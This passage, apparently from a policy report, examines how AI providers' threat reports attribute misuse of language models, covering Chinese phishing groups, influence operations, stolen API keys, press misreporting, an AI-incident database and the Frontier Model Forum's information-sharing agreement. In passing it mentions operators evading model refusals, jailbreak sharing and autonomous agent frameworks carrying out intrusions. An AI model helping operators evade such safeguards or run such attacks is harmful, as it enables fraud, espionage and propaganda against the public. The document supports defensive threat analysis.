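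The timing is consistent with the operator moving to Claude after losing access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI cites the case as a "striking illustration" of how operators switch between models, but it does not identify the model behind the posts of late August 2024, and the operator may have been using Claude before the ban. If the operator did replace OpenAI's models with Claude, the ban may have kept the returning accounts silent for less than three months.

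### UTA0388 and UNK_DropPitch

The evidence is better for the Chinese-language phishing group that used ChatGPT, because two outside security firms had described the group.

Proofpoint's *Phish and Chips* describes how the group, which Proofpoint named UNK_DropPitch, emailed investment analysts who specialised in Taiwan's semiconductor industry. The senders claimed to work for a fictitious investment firm. In April 2025 the emails delivered a backdoor, a program for controlling a computer remotely, which Proofpoint calls HealthKick.

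Two of the group's servers had names containing "elliot-alderson", after the hacker in the television series *Mr. Robot*, and the group used similar names in several email addresses. Proofpoint searched for the name and found more servers that the group probably controlled, several of which had been used in attacks on American academics and think tanks in June. An unusual name like this is a much better clue than the hosting company, which has many other customers.

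Volexity tracked a group it called UTA0388. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the group's emails appeared to come from senior researchers at invented organisations and were in English, Chinese, Japanese, French and German. In later waves, the attackers built trust over several messages before sending a malicious link. Volexity counted five variants of the group's backdoor, GOVERSHELL, and treated it as a successor to HealthKick. The malware therefore linked UTA0388 to the group Proofpoint tracked.

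Volexity suspected a language model partly because of oddities such as invented people and emails that made little sense as a whole. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns* adds that some emails mixed languages and that the malicious archives contained odd, irrelevant files. Volexity concluded with medium confidence that the group had used "automation, LLM or otherwise" to write and send some emails with little or no human oversight. It could not tell which model, if any, the group had used.

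OpenAI identified a model from its records. A ChatGPT account reportedly shared an email address with the group's phishing messages. That match ties the account to the group far more firmly than language or targets could, because two strangers are very unlikely to control the same mailbox. OpenAI does not reveal which address matched or how many accounts it banned. It would have needed its own telemetry to connect the rest of the cluster to that account.

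The content of the accounts supports the match. The users asked for help with programs written in Go, and some details of the code overlapped with published descriptions of GOVERSHELL and HealthKick. Their targets included Taiwan's chip industry and American think tanks. Their email signatures also contained implausible contact details, which fits the kind of fabrication Volexity had noticed.

OpenAI's records do not confirm everything Volexity inferred. They describe people carefully editing emails by adjusting the tone, replacing words to suit a region and adding references to particular institutions. The emails that seemed to have been sent without anyone reading them first may therefore have come from another system, perhaps the DeepSeek automation that the users had researched. OpenAI also mentions phishing content in Chinese, English and Japanese, but not the French and German found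 in Volexity's evidence. The group may have used a different model for those languages, or OpenAI may not have listed every language.

The sources may not be fully independent either. OpenAI published its report a day before Volexity's, but it already linked to Volexity's post. The two companies had presumably been in touch, so some of the agreement between their reports may come from sharing information. This does not weaken the email match, which anyone with both sets of records could check.

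### The overlap with Trellix's report

OpenAI had less evidence about the Korean-language accounts that overlapped with a campaign described by Trellix. The campaign's operators had phished South Korean diplomats, installed a remote-control program called XenoRAT, and used GitHub, a site where programmers store code, to send commands to infected computers.

OpenAI lists three similarities: the Korean language, the accounts' working hours and the themes of their requests. The hours fitted UTC+8, which includes China, and UTC+9, which includes both Koreas and Japan. Some users asked how to retrieve files from GitHub, but this is a common request among programmers. OpenAI mentions overlapping indicators but does not publish a shared email address, server or file.

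The phishing activity also differed partly in its focus. The emails that users drafted with ChatGPT were often about cryptocurrency and imitated government bodies or financial companies, while the campaign Trellix reported targeted diplomats, though the same people could have done both. Many of the accounts were active in narrow periods, and each seems to have been used mainly for one kind of task, such as building browser extensions or setting up VPNs. This could mean that an organised team was dividing up its work, but it does not show which team.

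OpenAI declined to attribute the accounts to North Korea itself. Connection records were unlikely to confirm or rule out a North Korean origin, because OpenAI blocks access from the country and anyone there would have to appear to connect from somewhere else.

A shared email address would have tied the accounts to Trellix's campaign, but OpenAI would still have relied on others to establish that North Korea was behind it. Suppose Alder is 80% sure that its accounts belong to a known group, and a security firm is 80% sure that the group works for a particular government. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that both are right is about 64%. A provider that matches its accounts to a group and then states the firm's conclusion as its own leaves out the uncertainty in the match.

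### Different names for the same group

Companies also name the groups they track according to different systems.

| Company | Example | What the name covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | GTG-20006 | An actor misusing AI; GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group" |
| Microsoft | Midnight Blizzard, Storm-2035 | Weather words indicate a country or motive; "Storm" and a number mark a group still under study |
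| Google | UNC2814 | An uncategorised cluster that Google has not assigned to an established group |
| OpenAI | A2Z, Stop News | Usually an operation, not the people behind it |
| Proofpoint | UNK_DropPitch | A cluster that Proofpoint has not observed for long enough to give a permanent number |

The most obvious problem with differing names is that they make reports hard to find. Someone searching for "UTA0388" would not find Proofpoint's earlier report, which includes email addresses and servers that a provider could check against its own records. Names can also change within one company. Daily Security Review's *Chinese APT Leveraged Claude AI for Automated Espionage Operation* calls the group in Anthropic's November 2025 espionage case GTG-1002. Anthropic's September 2026 report refers to a previously reported group as GTG-10002, which is apparently the same group with an extra digit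 in its name.

A list of equivalent names would solve only part of the problem, because companies use different evidence to decide who belongs to a group. Proofpoint sees emails and malware, while OpenAI sees accounts and prompts. OpenAI described its phishing cluster as "overlapping with" UTA0388 and UNK_DropPitch, so some members of one cluster may not belong to the others, a distinction that would be lost if the list treated all three names as synonyms.

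Some companies use or cite each other's names in their reports, which helps readers connect the reports and compare the evidence. OpenAI used Microsoft's name Storm-2035 for its Iranian case. Anthropic says its attribution of GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation, is consistent with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard. It also notes that Microsoft described the same method of attacking hotel guests' devices in July 2026, under the name CaptiveCrunch.

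In June 2025 Microsoft and CrowdStrike published a guide matching their names for threat groups, but they did not adopt a single naming system. CrowdStrike said the two companies had already reconciled the names of more than 80 groups. Google and Palo Alto Networks agreed to contribute, but the announcement did not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

Public catalogues collect names from many companies, but they depend on what volunteers and researchers add. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and the groups that use it, has an entry for UTA0388 that came from the open-source MISP Project and cites Volexity's report. The entry lists no malware for the group, even though Volexity had described five variants of GOVERSHELL. Mapping names across companies has made it easier to find reports about well-known hacking groups, but it cannot establish that two clusters have the same operator when nobody has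 compared the underlying evidence.

### Merging two operators or splitting one

Investigators may mistake two operators for one because they share something, as the freight gang and the reseller's other customers share a Birch account.

Shared malware can cause the same error. Proofpoint found a group it called UNK_FistBump using Voldemort, a backdoor it had previously seen only from TA415, an established Chinese group. Both had also written to Taiwanese chip companies from hacked university email accounts. But UNK_FistBump used a different kind of program to load another piece of malware, which connected directly to a fixed server address, while TA415 usually hid its servers behind the internet company Cloudflare. Chinese espionage groups often share tools, so Proofpoint kept the two names separate.

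Proofpoint faced a similar choice with UNK_DropPitch. One of the group's servers had a security certificate that researchers had previously found on servers used by several Chinese groups, including TA415. Proofpoint could not determine whether the certificate came with shared malware or from someone who set up servers for several groups. In either case, the certificate was weak evidence that UNK_DropPitch and TA415 were the same people.

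Public AI attack frameworks such as PentAGI are another kind of shared tool. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking criminal and a French-speaking activist using such frameworks in unconnected campaigns. Two unrelated intrusions can follow nearly the same steps because the same software planned them.

A series of resemblances can also make several operations look like one. OpenAI noticed that a Chinese influence operation it called "Nine—emdash Line" behaved somewhat like Spamouflage, an older and much larger propaganda operation, but found no technical links between them. Some videos from "Nine—emdash Line" had appeared in another operation, identified by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, that also resembled Spamouflage. "Nine—emdash Line" was also the earlier operation whose images turned up in OpenAI's June 2026 case. Although anyone can copy a public image, someone who treated each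 resemblance as a link could combine all four into one operation, which OpenAI did not do.

Investigators sometimes have reason to merge groups that use different tools. Anthropic found several sets of accounts whose users were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment. The affiliates used their own software and methods, but Anthropic concluded from their approaches and objectives that they belonged to the same overall operation. The published similarities would fit many extortion gangs, so readers have to trust that Anthropic had more evidence. Even if the conclusion is right, the operation has more than one operator, and evidence against one affiliate does not necessarily apply to the others.

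Stolen keys can cause both errors at once. The French-speaking activist ran a campaign for a month on other people's API keys and wrote software that rotated among them. A provider that sorted the requests by customer would split the activist's work among several accounts and combine it with the key owners' work. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and during that time the victim's account would have looked like the attacker's.

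When an operator's activity is split among several companies, each part looks less serious. In Kenya, one person used Claude to write batches of exactly 50 political tweets, and used the same template, word for word, to advertise shops. Anthropic could connect the political work with the marketing because both were in its records. It had found the operation after a tip from OpenAI about an operator who had returned to OpenAI's platform. Without the tip, Anthropic might have missed the account, or reported it as a new case, and then anyone adding up the two companies' cases would have counted the operator twice.

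## How published reports name other companies' models

OpenAI sent its tip about the Kenyan operator to one company. Everyone else has to rely on published threat reports, which tend to be precise about the publisher's own models and vague about other companies'. For example, OpenAI can list what an operator asked ChatGPT to do, but may cover the operator's other tools in half a sentence. Much of the public evidence about operators who combine models is in such half-sentences, so readers need to know how much the publisher is claiming in each one.

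### Recent reports compared

Providers write mainly from their own telemetry, while security firms sometimes have the attackers' files. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analysed prompt logs that Talos, Cisco's security research group, had collected from the machines of attackers using applications such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. No single provider could have assembled this collection from its own records.

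OpenAI's October 2026 report on two "false front" operations is more typical of provider reports. The Russian operation, which OpenAI calls "Dark Clark", mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI in most cases did not see the operators using its models to make campaign material. The exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, which Antoniuk (2026) describes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. A person could have read the scripts aloud, or the operators could have used a voice generator, but neither account mentions another company's model.

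| Report | How it refers to other companies' models | Evidence about those models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 (International Burke Institute) | Names none | Signs of machine translation, tool unknown |
| OpenAI, October 2026 ("false fronts") | None mentioned in press accounts | None mentioned in press accounts |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Usually by the job they did | Prompts and code that operators wrote with Claude |
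| Google, May 2026 (zero-day exploit) | Names none, but doubts that it was Gemini | Style of the code |
| Microsoft, February 2025 (Storm-2139 lawsuit) | Names OpenAI's DALL-E and mentions other companies' services | Its own logs for DALL-E, the network's relays for the rest |
| CrowdStrike, 2026 (Vapor Panda) | Names DeepSeek and "another commercial LLM" | Agent transcripts from the operators' controller |
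| Biasini, August 2026 | Names Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini | Prompt logs from attackers' machines |

Providers usually give exact versions only for models they run. Google identified the model in the PROMPTSPY malware as gemini-2.5-flash-lite, and Anthropic listed the Claude models operators had used. But Anthropic described the dating studio's non-Claude models by function and did not name the self-hosted model in the Chinese targeting software.

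Anthropic may know more about these models than it published. In several of its September cases, operators used Claude to build software that called another model. Such code normally contains the other model's name and the address of the service that runs it, so Anthropic could have read both in its own records. It had less evidence in the Bangladeshi case, where the operator apparently copied image prompts from Claude to another service manually. When a model is unnamed, readers cannot tell whether Anthropic didn't know the name or left it out.

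The companies also seldom say how confident they are about which other model was used. Google had high confidence that some model had helped with the exploit, but it gave no opinion on which. Anthropic's high and medium confidence levels for the two clusters writing about Chinese dissidents concerned the people behind the accounts, as did OpenAI's judgement that the accounts promoting the Burke Institute "very likely" originated in Russia. TeamT5 gave a rare estimate for the model itself when it wrote "likely DeepSeek" in its account of an attack on a Taiwanese company.

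Reports are even less clear about whether the other company knows. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI wrote that it had shared relevant indicators with "industry partners" in the Russian-language and Chinese-language hacking cases, but it did not name them, so outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek was included. OpenAI's August 2026 report mentions no sharing at all. According to Bot Mutiny, in October 2026 the company passed information on both operations to "the relevant authorities", which need not include any AI company.

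Some reports contain indicators outsiders can use. In August 2026 OpenAI linked to pages on the institute's website and named Telegram channels connected with the operators, including "Lahme Ente" (German for "lame duck") and "American Observer". Social networks could search for these names. An email address or a server would be more useful to another AI provider, but OpenAI published neither. Anthropic published a detail of that kind, the hosting identifier for the French advertising agency's sites.

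Journalists can sometimes identify publications that a provider's report leaves unnamed. OpenAI's October 2026 report covered nearly 100 articles that Iranian operators had placed under seven false names in about a dozen publications. Antoniuk notes that OpenAI named none of the publications. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) covers the same report, and according to Bot Mutiny, NPR identified two of the publications as the Daily Kos community section and Middle East Monitor. Other researchers can use those names to look for the articles.

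### What the standard wordings mean

In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that the Burke Institute's country reports were "not generated using our models". This phrase covers only the company's own models. It does not mean that another company's model wrote the text, or even that any AI did. OpenAI used almost the same wording about the institute's articles, and its sample suggested that most of them were copies of work by real academics.

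A few articles contained clues to their origin. One referred to Germany's former government as "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call this combination of parties the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* is the Russian word for traffic light. OpenAI reasonably concluded that someone had written the text in a Slavic language and that a machine had translated it. But many translation programs could make this mistake, so the phrase is much stronger evidence of the writer's language than of the tool used.

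The flat wording is also stronger than a failed search can usually support. Some of OpenAI's models are also open-weight, and if an operator self-hosts one, such as gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI has no record of that use. "We found no match in our records of ChatGPT and the API" would be safer, if those are the records it searched. OpenAI was more careful in October 2025, when it wrote that the Russian operation's newsreader clips "do not appear" to have come from its models.

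The October 2026 case involves a different kind of statement. OpenAI wrote that it "did not see" the Russian operators making most of their campaign material with ChatGPT, which describes the limits of what it observed. The operators could well have made that material without a second model, because much of the front organisation's published work appeared to be original research by its employees in Latin America. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to improve drafts of long articles. People or another model might have written those drafts, and evidence of ChatGPT's editing would look much the same either way.

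In October 2025, OpenAI used "not able to independently confirm" to express two different doubts. In the "Stop News" case, it could not confirm "which models they eventually used" to make the videos. This wording implies that the operators used some model, which the matching footage made very likely. In the Chinese phishing case, OpenAI was also unsure whether the operators had automated anything at all. Summarizing that case as "could not confirm the model" would omit the possibility that there was no second system.

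A company that writes "another AI tool" or "another commercial LLM" is claiming that a second tool existed, whether or not it knows the name. CrowdStrike's word "commercial" suggests a paid service that might have records. "Tool" is vaguer because it can mean a harness rather than a model. Biasini's list has the same problem because it includes Cursor, a coding program that can use models from several companies.

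Confirmation of a tool can be just as easy to misread. Bot Mutiny summarises a BleepingComputer report about a Chinese-speaking attacker who used Claude agents and ARTEX, the open-source harness from the Vapor Panda case, against South Korean banks. According to the summary, CrowdStrike confirmed the use of ARTEX. The evidence for Claude was separate and came from researchers who had found Claude Code session histories and memory files in the attacker's open directories. That evidence is good, but a reader might assume that CrowdStrike had confirmed Claude too.

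Reports can also take a model's name from the operator's own words, as OpenAI did in the "cyber special operations" case. A company that does this is vouching only for what the user typed. The version numbers in "DeepSeek-R1" and "Qwen2.5" came from the same unconfirmed document as everything else. An exact version is much stronger evidence when it comes from a provider's logs or from malware than when it comes from an official describing his colleagues' work.

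Investigators can check some of an operator's claims. The Dark Clark operators wrote that in May 2026 they had used a fake email address, supposedly belonging to an education authority in Lima, to tell schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press. It also found that the operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, and warned against accepting their claims at face value. A claim about a self-hosted model is harder to check because investigators have no equivalent of press coverage to look for.

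Alder's report on the freight gang could use all four wordings. Alder could truthfully report that the 200,000 emails did not come from its models, that the gang used another AI tool, and that Alder could not independently confirm which one. If a member of the gang had typed "Cedar writes the emails" into Alder's chatbot, Alder could also name Cedar. Readers would need to see the evidence for that name to judge whether to believe it.

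### How the press reported OpenAI's October 2025 findings

Many outlets covered OpenAI's October 2025 report, so comparing their stories with its text can show how the press handles cautious statements. The Chinese-language phishing group's activity involving DeepSeek looked exploratory. OpenAI wrote that the group had "researched further automation that could be achieved via DeepSeek".

Scripps News' *'Evolution, not revolution'* turned this into an automation "that would ultimately run on DeepSeek". It then described "another cluster" of Chinese-language accounts interested in malicious code and Taiwan's semiconductor industry, but in OpenAI's report the two are the same cluster. A reader would therefore count two groups instead of one, and would think that one of them had settled on DeepSeek.

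The same Scripps News story changed the scope of OpenAI's findings. It mentioned Claude and DeepSeek as examples of models that operators combined with ChatGPT for cyberattacks, phishing and scam messages, but OpenAI's example involving Claude was the actor behind A2Z, who ran influence operations. In a smaller change, the story left out "up to" from OpenAI's estimate that people used ChatGPT to identify scams "up to" three times as often as scammers used it.

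giga.law's *Report Says Chinese, Russian Hackers Using ChatGPT, DeepSeek* (2025) is only two sentences long, and it lost more in the shortening. It states as OpenAI's finding that users linked to China and Russia relied on ChatGPT together with other models, "such as China's DeepSeek", for phishing and influence operations. Someone could reasonably conclude from this that the Russian operation had used DeepSeek. OpenAI did not connect DeepSeek with the Russian videos, and it did not find that the Chinese group had used DeepSeek for phishing.

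CPO Magazine added a motive, writing that the attackers seemed to realise that ChatGPT had limitations and monitoring issues, and had asked about ways to "transition their work to DeepSeek". OpenAI gave no motive for their interest in DeepSeek and described the research as a possible extension of their work. CPO Magazine also attributed the activity to "Chinese intelligence". OpenAI had written more cautiously that the accounts had features consistent with work to meet Chinese intelligence requirements, which could describe a contractor as well as an intelligence officer.

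Some of the changes did little harm. OpenAI had written that the Russian operators' prompts were "apparently for use with other AI models", and The Washington Times (2025) reported that they "were then fed into another platform". The newspaper dropped the hedge, but the footage matched the prompts, so its version is probably true. Axios kept the uncertainty in its account of each case, writing that the video prompts were "seemingly" for another model and that the Chinese group "wanted" to run its automation on DeepSeek. It dropped the doubt only in the story's summary, which described the operators as planning with ChatGPT and then using other models to carry out their plans.

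The journalists may have known things that are not in the report, because Ben Nimmo and Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering, briefed reporters before it came out. But none of the remarks that Axios and Scripps News quoted from the briefing confirms that the phishing group used DeepSeek. Flossman told reporters that in every case OpenAI had seen gains in efficiency, "not new capabilities". In the report's more cautious summary, OpenAI says it found no evidence of new capabilities.

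OpenAI's text also made the error easier to make. Its executive summary mentions the group's research into DeepSeek, but the warning that OpenAI could not confirm the result appears only in the case study, more than ten pages later. A table in the same case study lists the group's activities, including automating the search for targets and the writing of messages "with external LLM API". Someone who read only the table would think the group had built the system. Similarly, the "Stop News" case study states twice that OpenAI could not confirm which service had made the videos, but then refers without a hedge to the operation's "more complex use of multiple AI tools".

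These changes matter to anyone who tries to measure misuse from press reports. A database could list the phishing group as a case of hackers using DeepSeek, and several articles would seem to support the entry, even though they all rely on a single report that doesn't support it.

### Google's wider evidence

Google Threat Intelligence Group published reports on 8 September and 16 November 2026, describing both as covering misuse of AI "including Gemini and other non-Google tools". The September report followed up the May report that described the zero-day exploit. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) summarises its finding that criminals and state-sponsored groups are increasingly using AI to automate and scale up their attacks. In November, Google reported that attackers were moving from basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent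 frameworks.

Google can make such claims about attackers in general, which Gemini's telemetry could not support, partly because it owns Mandiant, an incident-response business it bought in 2022. A company that discovers an intruder in its network may hire Mandiant to find out how the intruder got in, what they took and how to remove them. Mandiant's staff copy disks, examine the memory of running computers and read network logs. If the intruder used malware that calls an AI service, the staff may find the service's address and the model's name, whichever company runs the service.

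Google's two teams also publish together. *ARTEX and Friends* (30 October 2026) lists both as authors and gives advice on recovering from intrusions in which attackers used ARTEX or similar frameworks. Google can study such an intrusion without running the attacker's model, because the victim's systems show what the agents did. Google also owns VirusTotal, the collection where SentinelOne's researchers searched for malware containing AI keys.

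This evidence is broader than a provider's telemetry but often less exact about models. A victim's systems may show that an attacker used ARTEX without showing which model was making the decisions. Gemini's logs, by contrast, identify the model and the account but may not show whether an attack succeeded.

The incidents are not a random sample either. Victims have to notice an intrusion and be able to pay for help, which probably favours large organisations, and they may not allow Google to publish what it found. Google can still check one kind of evidence against the other. If Mandiant recovers a Gemini key from a victim's computer, Google can look up the account, but for a Claude key it has to ask Anthropic.

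Readers therefore have reason to check the source of each claim in these reports. A claim that attackers used Gemini may come from Google's own logs, but a claim that they used Claude must come from evidence Google found elsewhere or from someone else's report. The description of the reports' scope groups both kinds of claim together. Microsoft is in a similar position because it sells incident response and also hosts other companies' models.

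Google also has a product to sell. On the day the November report came out, it published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which presents the shift to autonomous attacks alongside a defence product that uses Gemini.

### The hackingincidents.ai record

Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity and AI, has tried to collect the published cases on his website, *AI Hacking Incidents*. It lists cyberattacks since January 2023 in which someone has reported or credibly suspected the use of AI. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, Miessler (2026) explains that he wanted to know how much attackers were really using AI and which tools they used.

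On 17 November 2026 the site listed 289 incidents. The reports named a model in 119 of them (41%). A single publisher had reported 201 of the incidents (about 70%), and two or more independent publishers had reported 57. The other 31 were known only through an incident database.

Miessler grades each incident by the strength of the evidence that the attackers used AI.

| Grade | What it requires | Incidents |
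|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that attackers used AI, and has evidence such as telemetry, recovered prompts or malware that calls a model | 146 |
| Strong | A credible security firm or agency infers the use of AI from traces such as the style of the code | 110 |
| Suspected | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand, from one secondary source or based on an attacker's own claim | 33 |

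The zero-day exploit Google reported would count as "strong" under these definitions, because Google inferred the use of AI from the script. The Chinese phishing group would count as "confirmed", because OpenAI had the group's ChatGPT records. But that grade would apply to the group's use of AI in general. If Miessler graded the claim about DeepSeek separately, it would be "suspected" at best.

The site's totals therefore can't show how many of the 119 model identifications rest on good evidence. The 146 confirmed incidents and the 119 with a named model add up to 265, which is less than 289, so the two groups might not overlap at all. All 119 could also be among the confirmed incidents. The overlap is surely much closer to complete than to zero, since a provider that confirms a case from its telemetry normally names its own model. To find out how often reports identify a *competitor's* model,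 someone would have to go through the incidents one by one.

Publishers did not deliberately withhold the names of all 170 unnamed models. The five incidents listed for 2023 all involve cloned voices or altered faces, such as a fake kidnapping call and a fraudulent video call. The victim of such a call has a recording at most and usually can't tell which program made it, so the publisher may have had no name to report.

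Counts by year need similar care. The list has 5 incidents for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to mid-November. AI misuse has probably grown a great deal, but providers and security firms have also begun to publish more often, and one publication can add several entries. Five of the 2024 entries cover the groups that OpenAI and Microsoft described in their companion reports that February. If the companies had described them as a single case, the year's total would have been 23.

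The change in what attackers use AI for is harder to explain by more frequent reporting alone. According to the reports, AI did not carry out the attack itself in any of the 2024 incidents, but it did so at least partly in 13 of 80 incidents in 2025 and 79 of 177 in 2026. Publishers may prefer to write about autonomous attacks because they are more striking, which would exaggerate the increase, but this preference is unlikely to account for all of it.

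Miessler writes that he has missed some incidents and got others wrong, and according to the site, the list counts only what people noticed and wrote up. The figures also change quickly. His newsletter of 18 November gives a total of 286, three fewer than the version of the site dated a day earlier. The site covers cyberattacks, so it is little help with influence operations, which provide much of the evidence that people combine models.

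His second site, the Offsec Harness Index, tracks 154 open-source harnesses for offensive security work. He found reports of attackers using 14 of them and links those harnesses to the incidents. This makes it easier to find every published attack that involved ARTEX, for instance. Knowing the harness does not identify the 170 unnamed models, since many of these harnesses can run whichever model the attacker chooses.

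### What a careful statement would contain

A company could tell readers most of what they need to know about another company's model in a short paragraph. The paragraph would give:

- the task that each model did, its version if known, and whether it ran on the developer's service, another company's servers or the operator's own machine
- the source of each claim, such as the company's own records, recovered prompts, the style of the code or the operator's word
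- separate levels of confidence for who the operator was, which model they used and whether the accounts belong together
- for any statement that the company's own models were not involved, the products and dates that it searched
- whether the company does not know a model's name or is withholding it
- whether it told the other company, and whether that company found matching activity
- indicators that others can search for, or a note that it has shared them privately

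A company may have good reasons to leave some of this out. Publishing an email address warns the operator to stop using it, and a police investigation may depend on secrecy. The company can still say that it is withholding something, so that readers at least don't assume it lacks the information.

The press coverage of October 2025 suggests one more precaution, which is to put the doubt next to the model's name wherever the name appears. Journalists and readers often see only the summary. Consider a sentence that many people might have written after reading the news that week:

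> Chinese hackers used ChatGPT together with DeepSeek for phishing.

OpenAI's published evidence supports a longer version:

A group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to draft phishing emails and debug malware, according to OpenAI's records. OpenAI found that the accounts overlapped with the hacking groups UTA0388 and UNK_DropPitch, and at least one account shared an email address with reported phishing messages. The users also researched how to automate phishing with DeepSeek, but OpenAI does not know whether they built such a system or, if so, which model it used. OpenAI has shared indicators with industry partners.

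OpenAI would need to add the dates of the activity, its confidence that the accounts belonged to those groups, and whether it had told DeepSeek.

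## What AI companies share with one another about misuse

OpenAI has not said whether it told DeepSeek about the phishing group. It was probably not required to, and DeepSeek does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the main body through which large American AI companies share information about risks. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, an industry non-profit, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

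### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

In March 2025 all the member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the most capable models. The announcement, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, lists three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and ways of corrupting its training data
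- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including information about possible attackers, their methods and cyber-threat indicators
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out hacking attacks or acting autonomously

The Forum had spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. It kept the scope narrow to concentrate on risks to national security and public safety.

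Suppose Alder and Birch are both members, and Alder has found a group using stolen keys. Alder must first decide whether its information fits one of the three categories. If it does, Alder can send it through a confidential channel, which the Forum designed to protect members' intellectual property and comply with competition law. Birch may use what it receives only for certain purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine, including detecting threats, profiling the people behind them and improving safeguards. For example, Birch's investigators could search its logs for the group's email addresses, but its sales staff could not use those addresses to study Alder's customers.

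Outsiders know little else about the process. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details of how members exchange information. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) called the agreement's implementation and use unclear. The list of permitted uses partly answers that criticism, but the Forum's 2026 publications do not explain what a submission must contain, whether it goes to every member, how long a recipient may keep it, or whether the recipient must report back.

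Public accounts of this sharing also give few specific results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) states that members had successfully shared information, from "security vulnerabilities and jailbreak repositories to enhanced safety protocols". The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on prompts about biology and hacking whose purpose could be harmless or harmful. In May it called the first year's results "promising" and said that shared information had led to concrete improvements at member firms. Meserole (2026), who directs the Forum, told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had successfully established the sharing mechanism (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

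None of these accounts gives the number of items shared or describes a case in which one member found an operator using another member's information. Most of the examples are about defending the models themselves. If Alder shares a jailbreak, Birch can block it for everyone. This is valuable, but Birch will not learn from it that the person trying the jailbreak was banned from Alder last week. To learn that, Birch needs an indicator such as an email address, which the "threats" category allows members to share in at least some cases.

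The Forum has good reason to keep the details secret, because publishing a collection of jailbreaks would help attackers. Publishing the number of shared indicators and confirmed matches would help them much less.

### Whether the agreement covers a paying fraudster

The definition of "threats" fits someone who breaks into a service better than it fits a customer who misuses one. The freight gang had permission to use the model until Alder banned its account. If the model only answered the gang's questions, the gang did not manipulate it either. If the gang had used a jailbreak, Alder could have shared the jailbreak as a vulnerability, but the gang's email address would have been harder to fit under the definition.

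On a broader reading, Alder could argue that using its model for fraud is unauthorised because its terms of service forbid fraud. But that reading would make almost every breach of the terms a "threat", which is hard to reconcile with a scope that the Forum calls "deliberately narrow".

The published definitions would probably apply to some of the real cases as follows.

| Case | Covered? | Why |
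|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139's use of stolen Azure keys | Yes | The network had no permission to use the service |
| The virology platform that avoided Claude's refusals | Probably | Its developer evaded safeguards in a field that the agreement names |
| The intrusions into Mexican government agencies | Probably | Hacking attacks are a listed capability of concern, although that category describes what models can do, not who used them |
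| Batches of political tweets from Kenya | Doubtful | The operator wanted ordinary writing, though returning after a ban may count as unauthorised access |
| The freight gang's planning with Alder | Doubtful | The gang used its own account to plan an ordinary fraud |

In practice the Forum has sometimes gone further. When it announced the agreement, it said it had helped notify researchers at other firms about OpenAI's threat reports, which cover scams and propaganda as well as hacking. Alder's investigators could also write to Birch directly about the gang, but they would then have to rely on whatever legal protection exists outside the agreement.

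### Developers outside the Forum

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, a list that runs through July 2026, shows no new member since Amazon and Meta, and Meserole named the same six companies in June. In February the Forum said it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier model developers, but it has not announced which ones.

The developers outside include xAI, which makes Grok and is now part of SpaceX, and Mistral in France. The Chinese developers are outside too, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and Z.ai (the maker of GLM). Together, these companies publish most of the open-weight models that have appeared in recent cases.

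The absence of these developers makes little difference when an operator self-hosts a model. It matters more when an operator uses DeepSeek's own service, or a hosting company such as Groq or Hugging Face. Amazon, Google and Microsoft may be able to fill some of this gap, because their cloud platforms offer models from developers outside the Forum. These Forum members might find an operator's requests to those models in their own cloud records.

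Expanding the agreement to Chinese companies would be difficult. An American provider might worry that an indicator sent to a company in China would reach the operator it was investigating. American providers have also publicly accused several Chinese developers of copying their models. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under export control and competition law.

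### Direct contact and other channels

Investigators at different companies can also contact one another directly. OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about the Kenyan operator is the clearest public example. When OpenAI says only that it has shared indicators with "industry partners", readers cannot tell whether anyone found a match. A published report can serve the same purpose, as Anthropic's did when OpenAI linked the influence-for-hire case to A2Z. But a report may come out months after the activity, when other companies may already have deleted their records.

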